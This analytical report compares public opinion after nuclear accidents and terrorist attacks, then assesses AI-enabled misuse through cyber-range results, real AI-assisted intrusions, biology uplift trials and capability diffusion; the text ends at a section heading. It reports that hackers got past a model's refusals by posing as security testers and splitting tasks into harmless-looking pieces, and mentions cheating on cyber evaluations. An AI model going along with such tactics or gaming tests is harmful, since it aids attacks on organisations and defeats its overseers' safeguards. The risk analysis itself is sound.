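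In a 1994 review of three decades of polls, the sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap found that about 60 per cent of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants before the accident and about 30 per cent opposed it. Just after the accident, about 45 per cent were on each side. The share with no opinion fell from over 20 per cent to under 10, so some of the new opponents had probably been undecided before, rather than in favour. The figures from before the accident add up to more than 100 per cent, so they evidently come from more than one series of polls. A 1976 poll cited in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* found 48 per cent in favour and 31 per cent against, which leaves about a fifth undecided.

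Part of the drop in support for nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident was temporary. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* tracks responses to a question that the polling firm Harris asked repeatedly. Supporters of new plants led opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by 1 point just after it. By August 1979 the lead was back to 19 points. It disappeared for a while in the autumn, when a presidential commission published its report on the accident, and was 12 points in January 1980. Support then declined again, and opponents became the majority during the 1980s.

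The accident was only one cause of that decline. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* (Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues, 2018) reports that American support for nuclear power had been falling since the mid-1970s. In October 1978, five months before the accident, a Harris poll found for the first time that a clear majority opposed having a nuclear plant in their own community. The result was 56 per cent to 35, and it hardly changed after the accident.

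The wording of a poll question could affect the results more than the accident did. Resources for the Future compared twelve questions that linked new nuclear plants to safety, and found that opposition varied by 40 percentage points with how much reassurance the question offered. Between 67 and 75 per cent approved of a halt to new plants until safety issues were resolved, but only 21 to 26 per cent objected to new licences if the government insisted on better standards. Many people seem to have wanted nuclear power with stricter rules, so a poll could count them as supporters or opponents depending on its wording.

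### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months and spread fallout across Europe. In March 2011, a tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima, in Japan, and more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

Bauer and colleagues compared the three accidents with polls from dozens of countries. They measured

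$$\text{acceptance} = \frac{\text{favour}}{\text{favour} + \text{oppose}},$$

which leaves out people with no opinion. By this measure, the American change from 60–30 to 45–45 is a fall from 0.67 to 0.50. Outside the country where the accident happened, reactions varied widely. The median fall was 0.11 after Three Mile Island (in 11 countries), 0.33 after Chernobyl (in 17) and 0.17 after Fukushima (in 32). The sets of countries differ, so the comparison is rough. Across Europe, opposition rose after Chernobyl and then returned to its long-term trend.

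Sources disagree about how Chernobyl affected American opinion of nuclear power. Rosa (2001), in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, argues that the accident turned ambivalence into lasting opposition, and cites a March 1999 poll in which 60 per cent opposed building more plants and 26 per cent favoured it. *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, by Bisconti Research, which specialises in polling on nuclear energy, describes only a slight dip that was over by the autumn. Different questions may explain some of the disagreement, since a person can accept the existing reactors without wanting more. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* reports another 1999 poll, by the Associated Press, in which 45 per cent supported using nuclear power to make electricity.

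GlobeScan's *Opposition to Nuclear Energy Grows* (2011) compares public opinion across countries before and after Fukushima. The firm asked the same question in 2005 and in the summer of 2011. Respondents could choose to build more reactors, to keep the existing ones without adding to them, or to close them all as soon as possible. The table counts both of the last two answers as opposition to new reactors.

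| Country | Against new reactors, 2005 | Against new reactors, 2011 | Close them all, 2005 | Close them all, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 73% | 90% | 26% | 52% |
| France | 66% | 83% | 16% | 25% |
| Russia | 61% | 80% | 20% | 43% |
| Mexico | 51% | 82% | 23% | 43% |
| Japan | 76% | 84% | 15% | 27% |
| United States | 49% | 58% | 20% | 14% |

In Britain, support for new reactors rose from 33 to 37 per cent. In the US it barely moved, from 40 to 39 per cent, so GlobeScan describes American opinion as stable. But opposition there grew by nine points as fewer people gave no answer, much as it did after Three Mile Island. The two polls were six years apart, so Fukushima may not have caused all the change. Over a shorter period, Gallup's *Americans Still Favor Nuclear Power a Year After Fukushima* (2012) puts American support for using nuclear energy at 57 per cent both just before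 the accident and a year later.

Researchers have had little success explaining which countries react most. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) uses a poll of 41 countries taken within a month of the accident. Support for nuclear power fell from 51 to 46.5 per cent. However, people gave their earlier views from memory, and interviewers asked for them just after reminding them of the accident, which probably exaggerated the change. Support fell more in countries closer to Japan, but this effect disappeared when China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam were excluded. A country's dependence on nuclear power made no clear difference.

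Bauer and colleagues suggest that memories of earlier accidents shape the response to a new one. Countries that reacted strongly to Chernobyl also tended to react strongly to Fukushima, with a correlation of 0.84. But they had data on both reactions for only 11 countries, and reactions to Three Mile Island did not predict reactions to Fukushima at all.

### How support came back

Support for nuclear power rose in most countries after the initial reaction to Fukushima. Ipsos (2011) polled 24 countries in April 2011, when 95 per cent of respondents had heard of the damage to the plant. By a later Ipsos poll, reported in Nuclear Engineering International, support had risen in all of them except Japan, Poland and Spain.

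American support for nuclear power reached 62 per cent in 2010, fell below half by 2016 and recovered to 61 per cent in 2025, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) reports that the share who want more nuclear plants rose from 43 per cent in 2020 to 59 per cent in 2025. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that a record 46 per cent wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power in March 2026, although 53 per cent still opposed a plant in their own area. Local opposition had been 63 per cent in 2001.

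Fear of accidents may have faded less than these figures suggest. When Pew Research Center asked for reasons, 44 per cent of opponents named safety. Among supporters, 40 per cent said nuclear power is clean and only 13 per cent said it is safe. Gallup suggests that fuel prices drive much of the change in support. Opposition was highest in 2016, when gas was cheap, and support grew during the inflation after 2021. Worries about health, safety and waste have generally eased since 2018, according to ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026), but ecoAmerica is an advocacy group, and several of its questions mention affordable or cleaner energy, which invites agreement. On balance, people seem to have returned to nuclear power more because they wanted its benefits than because they stopped worrying about it.

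### Dread, trust and the news

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on many qualities, and found that the ratings formed two main clusters. One was dread, which people feel most about hazards they cannot control and that could kill many at once. The other was unfamiliarity, which covers hazards that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored high on both. In an early study, members of the League of Women Voters and students each ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts ranked it 20th, and their rankings followed expected deaths more closely.

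Slovic also argued that people read an accident as a signal. A train crash that kills many passengers causes little wider alarm, because people already know that trains sometimes crash. A small accident in an unfamiliar system suggests that the people in charge don't understand the system, and that worse may follow. This helps explain why the accident at Three Mile Island had such an effect even though it killed nobody. It doesn't explain why Americans reacted so much less in 1961, when an experimental army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed its three operators, or why opinion differs between countries even though radiation is equally invisible in all of them.

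Dread also does not easily explain one of the Harris results. A week after Three Mile Island, 67 per cent of Americans called nuclear plants very or somewhat safe, up from 64 per cent the previous October. The share who called them "not so safe" rose by only 2 points, as Resources for the Future notes. Many people turned against new plants without coming to see nuclear plants as more dangerous than before.

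After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the public may have lost trust in the people running nuclear plants. During the accident, a spokesman for the plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, ruled out a meltdown, but the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission soon said that one was possible. The governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. About 140,000 people left, and many later gave the conflicting information as a reason. In repeated polls, majorities accused the company of concealing the danger. People viewed the regulator more favourably, with 44 per cent rating its performance positively and 41 per cent negatively.

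In 1993 Slovic proposed that trust is much easier to lose than to gain. He had asked roughly 100 students how 45 imaginary news stories about a nuclear plant would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news had far more effect than good news, and the only good news that helped much was that local citizens had joined an advisory board with legal power to shut the plant down. The difference may partly come from the stories themselves, because an accident is a definite event while a year of safe operation is mostly an absence of events. The students were also reacting to fiction, and the study did not track their trust over time. Still, the advisory board result is useful to regulators because it suggests that power to stop a plant reassures people more than a good record does.

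Press coverage may also explain changes in support. Three Mile Island took up about 40 per cent of American evening television news in the first week after the accident. Allan Mazur, who studied such controversies, argued that opposition to risky technologies rises and falls with the amount of reporting (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 1994). Support dipped when the commission's report put the accident back in the headlines, which fits his argument, although people may have been reacting to what the report revealed.

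Reactions to the Three Mile Island accident differed between countries. About 97 per cent of the French had heard of it, and 76 per cent considered it serious or catastrophic, according to Resources for the Future's *The Accident Heard Around the World*. Yet French opposition to nuclear power, if anything, kept falling. Opposition rose sharply in Canada and Sweden but barely changed in Japan and West Germany. Public opinion may depend more on what journalists say about the risk at home than on how much they write about an accident. After Fukushima, a large share of German and Belgian newspaper articles discussed the consequences for their own countries, while British papers did so less, as Latré and colleagues note.

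The film *The China Syndrome* may have prepared Americans to expect the worst from Three Mile Island. It is about a power company that covers up a near-meltdown, and it opened twelve days before the accident. One character warns that a nuclear accident could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. *Time* and *Newsweek* both drew on the film in their coverage, and investigators for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission thought it had greatly affected how people saw the accident. But journalists' comparisons to the film don't measure public opinion, and opinion moved further after Chernobyl, even though no similar film had come out just before it.

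### Support for surveillance after attacks

After an accident, people can demand restrictions on a power company, but after an attack their government may ask them to accept restrictions on themselves. In September 2001, shortly after the 9/11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, 55 per cent of Americans told Pew that the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism, up from 29 per cent in 1997. By 2005 the figure had fallen to 40 per cent. The Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 had a similar but smaller effect. About half of Americans expected to give up some liberties just after it, compared with about 30 per cent a year later.

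Pew asked what people think will be necessary, which is not quite the same as what they want. Gallup asked whether the government should take all steps necessary to prevent terrorism even if that violated people's basic civil liberties. In January 2002, 47 per cent agreed. The share fell to 33 per cent by that September, a year after the attacks, and to 25 per cent in 2011.

Trust also affects public support after attacks, but here it helps the government. Americans' trust in Washington rose sharply after the September 11 attacks because they blamed a foreign enemy, whereas after Three Mile Island they blamed the people who were asking for their trust. The political scientists Darren Davis and Brian Silver surveyed Americans between November 2001 and January 2002. People who felt more threatened were more willing to give up liberties for security, but those who distrusted the government were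 much less willing, even when they felt threatened.

Support can return after a new attack. In July 2013, weeks after Edward Snowden revealed how much data American intelligence agencies were collecting, 35 per cent of Americans told Pew that anti-terrorism policy did not go far enough to protect the country. In December 2015, after attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, 56 per cent said so.

The Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, before the public mood had settled. Sixteen of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Support had dropped long before then, but in 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent. Congress also acted after letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in the autumn of 2001. The following year it required background checks, which are still in force, for people who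 work with listed pathogens.

### From opinion to policy

Orders for American reactors collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so the public reaction to it can't explain the collapse. Utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, and they later cancelled every one they had ordered after 1973. Electricity use was growing more slowly than they had forecast, while interest rates and building costs had climbed. New safety requirements after the accident made plants under construction more expensive, which probably contributed to the cancellation of some of them. Public support was not enough to revive the industry later. When Gallup found majority support for nuclear power in 2012, it noted that cheap shale gas had made new reactors a doubtful investment.

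The effect of public opposition on nuclear policy depended heavily on political institutions in France and Germany. In the 1970s, people in both countries held similar views of nuclear power, and both countries had large protests. The French government had committed to a huge building programme, which a state-owned company carried out, and opponents had no strong party or sympathetic court to turn to. German opponents could delay plants in the courts, and in 1980 they helped found the Green Party, which entered the national government in 1998 and negotiated a gradual phase-out of nuclear power.

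Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of German reactors in 2010, then reversed the decision within months of the Fukushima accident. By then, large majorities in both Germany and France opposed new reactors, but in the GlobeScan poll Germans were twice as likely as the French to want existing ones closed quickly. Germany shut its last three reactors in April 2023. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month, 59 per cent of Germans thought this was a mistake. The phase-out, like the Patriot Act, was adopted in the months after a shock and continued after public support for it had faded.

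Strong public feeling also doesn't guarantee that the resulting rules are good. President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island recommended replacing the five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with a single administrator. Carter kept the NRC and gave its chairman more power. The NRC tightened its requirements, but critics pointed to internal reports that it sometimes failed to inspect plants at all and that its staff lacked the technical knowledge to judge what needed changing.

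The industry may have done more by itself. Within nine months of the accident, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant. They had a strong motive, because another accident anywhere would have damaged them all. Over the next two decades, the typical American reactor's output rose from a little over 60 per cent of its maximum to about 90 per cent, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Public opinion has changed, so has nuclear power*. High output doesn't prove that a plant is safe, but it does show that the plant isn't constantly breaking down. Federal rules also became stricter over the same years, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to the institute.

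### Which parts of the pattern recur

The best-supported part of the pattern is that public opinion changes quickly after a shock and later reverts, at least partly. This happens after both accidents and attacks, and in many countries, though Japan was still an exception when Ipsos polled again after Fukushima. The size of the change is much harder to predict, since the same accident moved opinion in neighbouring countries in opposite directions. Decisions made soon after a shock have also persisted in German energy policy and American surveillance law, but these are conspicuous examples, and shocks that led to no lasting decision are studied less.

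The evidence for the effect of a film and for the claim that self-regulation achieved more than the government's reforms comes only from Three Mile Island. There is slightly more evidence that contradictory official statements reduce public confidence, since confidence in governments' handling of nuclear power also declined after Chernobyl. However, there is no comparable accident in which officials gave a clear and accurate account from the start.

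All of these polls were taken after a single shock, or after a few that came years apart. If a destructive technology became easy to misuse, another attack could come before support for controls had faded. The rise in 2015 suggests that support would then stay high for longer, which would give governments more time to design controls but also make bad ones harder to repeal.

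## How far AI has made misuse easier

A tool's uplift is how much it raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. A controlled trial measures uplift directly by giving the tool to some people and withholding it from others, but nobody can run one on real attacks. Tests of an AI model working alone show what the model can do but not its uplift, since a model that can break into a network adds little for someone who could have broken in anyway. Reports of real attacks show how criminals and spies use AI, but they cover only the attacks that somebody noticed. The public evidence on hacking is mostly tests and incident reports, while the evidence on biology is mostly tests and one sizeable randomized trial.

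### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds imitation computer networks for models to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, is a company network with stronger protection and no deliberately planted way in.

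| Network | Model and developer | Reported in 2026 | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | December | None |
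| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | December | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | December | 12 of 12 |

No model had finished The Last Ones before April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, an average of 16 steps, against 22 for Mythos Preview. The May figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

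Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least as wide as 3 against 6 would occur by chance more than a third of the time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 2 in 10 when AISI first published its result. The difference may matter little to an attacker, because five independent tries with a 3 in 10 chance each give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. But this assumes that nobody notices the failures. The Last Ones had no active defenders and did not penalise models for setting off alarms.

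AISI also measures a "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human experts' working time, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows in a year by a factor of

$$2^{12/d}.$$

In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time, *d*, at 8 months, or growth of 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9 times a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. It is hard to tell how much better, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The task lengths are also uncertain, since AISI timed experts on little more than a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. Still, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from separate software tests by METR, a research non-profit, so the fast growth is probably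 not due to AISI's choice of tasks.

The Zero Energy results are much less likely to be due to luck. The table gives the counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, excluding one run that stopped because of an unrelated fault. GPT-5.6 Sol never finished, even though in July it had the best result on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models worked out new techniques and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra.

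AISI calls these results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable description of the models' abilities, since they might do better with a larger budget or a person guiding them. But the results don't set a minimum for attacks on real companies, because the models ran with their safeguards off, no security staff watching, and some standard Windows protections disabled. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start.

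Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided, but he says the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. He also thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

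*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate report by the security company Irregular, found large but less complete gains. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on challenges involving real software and hardware was 63 per cent at the easy level, 30 at medium and 39 at hard, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to difficulty for models. Such scores can also mislead if a model finds a shortcut through the test. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

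### Attacks on real organizations

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers got past Claude's refusals by pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences and by splitting the work into tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved a few important decisions.

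The hackers got into only a few of their targets. Claude's results sometimes included passwords that didn't work, or public information presented as a secret discovery, so somebody had to check them. The hackers mostly used standard tools that anyone can download. Anthropic is the only source for most of this, and security researchers complained that it had published too little technical detail for them to verify its account. If that account is accurate, AI saved a lot of labour for a group that already had skill, money and a state behind it. We can't tell from this case whether an amateur could have done the same.

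The hackers of 2025 had to build their own system around Claude, but since July 2026 attackers have been able to download ARTEX, a free program for testing network security. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the attack. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* notes that the program contains no AI model of its own but connects to outside ones, including Claude, GPT and several open-weight models. In November the FBI warned that criminals had been using ARTEX since at least August against banks, government, healthcare and other sectors. The developer had withdrawn the program in October, but copies were already circulating. The security firm Check Point found 1,608 ARTEX control panels that anyone on the internet could reach, though some may belong to legitimate testers.

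Several state-linked groups also use the ARTEX AI framework. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes one Chinese group that went from choosing targets to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In another case, an AI agent went from searching public code for passwords to stealing data in five minutes. ARTEX speeds up attacks but, according to Microsoft, uses no new techniques. By default, it does not conceal its activity, and it sends bursts of requests faster than any person could, which makes its attacks easier to detect in a network's records. The NCSC warns that later programs may be stealthier.

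The effect of such programs depends on who benefits. If they mostly help existing hackers, each can attack more targets. If they also enable people who could not hack before, more people can cause an incident, which raises the expected number of incidents in the earlier calculation. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, supports the second view, saying that ARTEX has let criminals with few resources carry out complex attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. The groups Microsoft names are established, and Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) describes them as speeding up work they already did. So far, there is better evidence that experienced attackers have become faster than that new ones have arrived.

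In the autumn of 2026, several governments blamed AI for attacks on their systems. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) covers a breach of Canada's online export permit system, an attack that forced some services of the UK's welfare and pensions department offline, and another that made the European Commission shut down several applications. Canada did not link the three attacks. Investigators reportedly found ARTEX in the attack on the Commission, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). None of the governments has shown that the attackers would have failed without AI, and the Canadian government said many of the techniques and weaknesses were well known.

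If AI were already causing many more serious attacks, national statistics should eventually show it. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that in the year to August 2026 the NCSC dealt with 337 incidents that needed its support, 80 of them nationally significant. The NCSC's figures for the year before were 429 and 204, so serious incidents fell while the models were improving quickly. This is less reassuring than it looks, because the count ends about when criminals began to use ARTEX, it includes only attacks that victims reported, and the NCSC may have changed how it classifies them. But the fall is still evidence against the idea that better test scores lead to damage straight away.

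### Biology

AISI tests models on biology and chemistry questions that experts with doctorates or similar experience also answered. The experts scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. By late 2025, models had far surpassed them in biology and were catching up quickly in chemistry. But AISI adds that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the help an experienced researcher gives in a laboratory.

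Models also help people plan. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. That is a large effect, but only on writing the plan. Carrying it out also requires tacit knowledge, and a lack of that knowledge held back earlier weapons programmes.

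In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks resemble part of the work of making a virus. Only four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks.

The trial's counts are too small to give a precise estimate. A rough calculation from them gives a 95 per cent interval for the success rate with AI of about a fifth to nearly three times the unaided rate. The trial is therefore good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not make a novice five times as likely to finish, but they could have doubled the chance. The trial also suggests that the fivefold gain in planning didn't carry over to laboratory work, although the two studies used different people and tasks.

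A later analysis of the same data pooled the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. The estimate still matters because small gains multiply across the steps of a project. If a project has three steps, making each 1.4 times as likely to succeed would make finishing 2.7 times as likely, provided the steps are independent and none is already close to certain. The same calculation gives 0.4 times at the low end of the interval and 18 times at the high end, so the trial does not settle whether the help was useless or considerable.

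We can't infer much from either result about the models of late 2026. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of novices using them, and models have improved a good deal since mid-2025, at least on tests. Novices may still be held back by something written advice can't fix, such as unsteady hands or failing to notice that a sample looks wrong, in which case a better model would help little. Or the older models may have failed to diagnose mistakes that newer ones would catch. Only another trial could distinguish between these explanations, and newer models will have replaced the ones it tested by the time it is published.

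In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This is the company's assessment of its own product, and no outsider has published a trial confirming it. But it is consistent with the trial of novices. A trained team already has the manual skill and equipment, so better advice removes an obstacle that is holding it back, whereas a novice with the same advice still has to learn to do the work. If so, AI's help in biology has gone mainly to the stronger actors so far. That is somewhat reassuring, because in Sandberg and Nelson's model the risk becomes much greater when the weaker, more numerous actors start to succeed.

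### How a capability spreads

The ability to break into a hardened network belongs at first to a few companies. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why it doesn't stay with them. Computing gets cheaper, and better algorithms get more performance out of the same amount of it. Suppose a developer spends *B* dollars on training a model, and let *E* stand for how much useful computing a dollar buys once both improvements are counted. The developer's effective computing is *B* × *E*. A capability that requires an amount *C* therefore costs

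$$B = \frac{C}{E}.$$

If *E* doubles every year, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $12.5 million in three years. More developers could then afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. By then, a leading company that still spends $100 million would get eight times as much effective computing and could build something nobody had before. They call this the performance effect. Both effects come from the same improvements, so the leader may still be ahead even when others can cheaply imitate last year's model.

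This is partly good news for governments. New dangers tend to appear first at a few large companies, where officials can look for them, which gives everyone else some warning before the capability spreads. The length of the warning depends on the gap in spending. In this simple model, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget reaches the same point after *E* has grown tenfold, which takes a little over three doublings. The delay is 40 months at one doubling a year and 20 months at two.

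The measured delays are far shorter. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were 4 months behind the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on short tasks, but only got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November, on The Last Ones.

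*E* would have to double about every five weeks for a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget to be only four months behind. That is implausibly fast, so the followers must have other advantages. They can read published research, train their models on the leading models' answers, and avoid experiments that have already failed elsewhere. The leaders may also spend much of their money on things these tests don't measure.

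A lag measured on older models may not hold for newer ones. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Haigh, working from a lag of four to six months, expects that during 2027 open models will become comparable to Astra at hacking. Safeguards would then matter much less, since anyone with the weights can remove them. They already made little difference in AISI's tests, where DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model, occasionally refused a task and the testers asked again.

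People disagree about how fast the price of using a model is falling. In March 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given test score was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. Part of the difficulty is that models are priced by the amount of text they process. Newer models often process far more text to do the same job, so the price per task can stay the same even as the price per word falls.

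AISI's figures show that a single rate of price decline can be misleading. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6, while DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, against $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. The price fell by a factor of about 2.5 in the first pair and about 45 in the second, although the models in each pair came out four or five months apart. These are advertised prices, which may reflect competition as much as the cost of running the model.

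The exact rate may hardly matter to an attacker any more. A median run on Zero Energy cost a few hundred dollars at most, which is less than a skilled person would charge for the same hours. The main obstacle to using Astra this way is that the public cannot get it without its safeguards. Once a comparable open model exists, a lower price would mostly affect how many targets one person can afford to attack.

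### Obstacles that remain

Many security officials think AI has exposed an old problem more than it has created a new one. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that the danger looms "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can now exploit long-neglected weaknesses on a huge scale (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*). The NCSC found that 88 per cent of incidents at large organizations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account. The Astra models' original research on Zero Energy weakens this view a little, but nobody has publicly documented criminals doing anything similar.

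Horne's point is good advice for anyone running a network, since the old remedies still work, but it is a poor argument that the risk hasn't grown. Speed and scale are part of how easy something is to misuse, and an attacker who can try many more targets in the same time doesn't need new methods to do more harm. Motive is a better reason for doubt. NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, so the number of people trying may rise more slowly than the number who could.

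Attackers also need things that a model can't supply. A thief with stolen data still has to sell it, or collect a ransom and launder the money, without getting caught. Someone trying to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and a place to work. A group also needs organization, which secrecy undermined in the weapons programmes that Ouagrham-Gormley studied. AI might ease that problem, because a group that can ask a model running on its own computer could bring fewer experts into the secret. This is conjecture, as nobody has measured it, but it is a reason not to assume that the organizational obstacle will last as long as the physical ones.

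Defenders have the same tools, and in some ways they are better placed to use them. They can often get a leading model months before an open-weight equivalent appears, they know their own systems, and they can search them for flaws without having to hide. But flaws take longer to repair than to find. Haigh advises organizations to fix weaknesses within hours, but some old systems can't be fixed at all and have to come offline. The European Commission first detected the attack on its systems on 22 October and had restored most of the affected applications by 19 November, four weeks later. Some attackers using ARTEX have gone from a list of targets to privileged access in an afternoon.

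The delay is even longer in biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a new vaccine has to pass trials, be manufactured and be given to people individually. Even if AI helped vaccine designers as much as it helped attackers, the attackers would gain more until trials, manufacturing and delivery also became faster.

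## Restricting access to AI or adapting to its spread

Governments can try to lengthen the few months between when a dangerous AI capability first appears and when it spreads widely, or they can use that time to prepare. As with uranium and encryption, lengthening the delay depends on whether anything involved is scarce enough to control.

### AI in the dual-use scheme

Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to fall in the dead zone, where states need inspections to verify a deal but cannot tolerate them. Hickey's *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) applies their theory to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt for many products. Integration is high because states will want these models throughout their economies to raise productivity. Distinguishability is mostly low because a model that answers customers' questions can also sort intelligence reports. Hickey expects distinguishability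 to fall further as models become more general.

Hickey's rating is "very low" for algorithms, "low" for data, "low/medium" for computing power, "medium" for software built on a model and "high" for military hardware. The American Aegis missile defence system shows why hardware is easier to interpret. Aegis could stop short- and medium-range missiles but not long-range ones, so in 2009 the US could plan to use it against Iran without seeming to threaten Russia's deterrent. A model that could predict the path of any missile would be a less clear signal, although the interceptors would still have a limited range.

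These ratings are one author's judgement, but an inspector would clearly struggle with algorithms and data. A model's weights fit in a file small enough to copy without anyone noticing. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on specialised data, could turn a civilian model into a military one soon after the inspector left.

Chips are easier to track. A single company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones, and it has few customers. Training a frontier model also uses so much electricity and gives off so much heat that satellites can help find the data centre. But finding the chips doesn't reveal what they are for, since people can use the same chips to model the climate or plan a war. Hickey therefore calls chip controls a coarse tool that restricts civilian and military work together.

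### Treating chips like uranium

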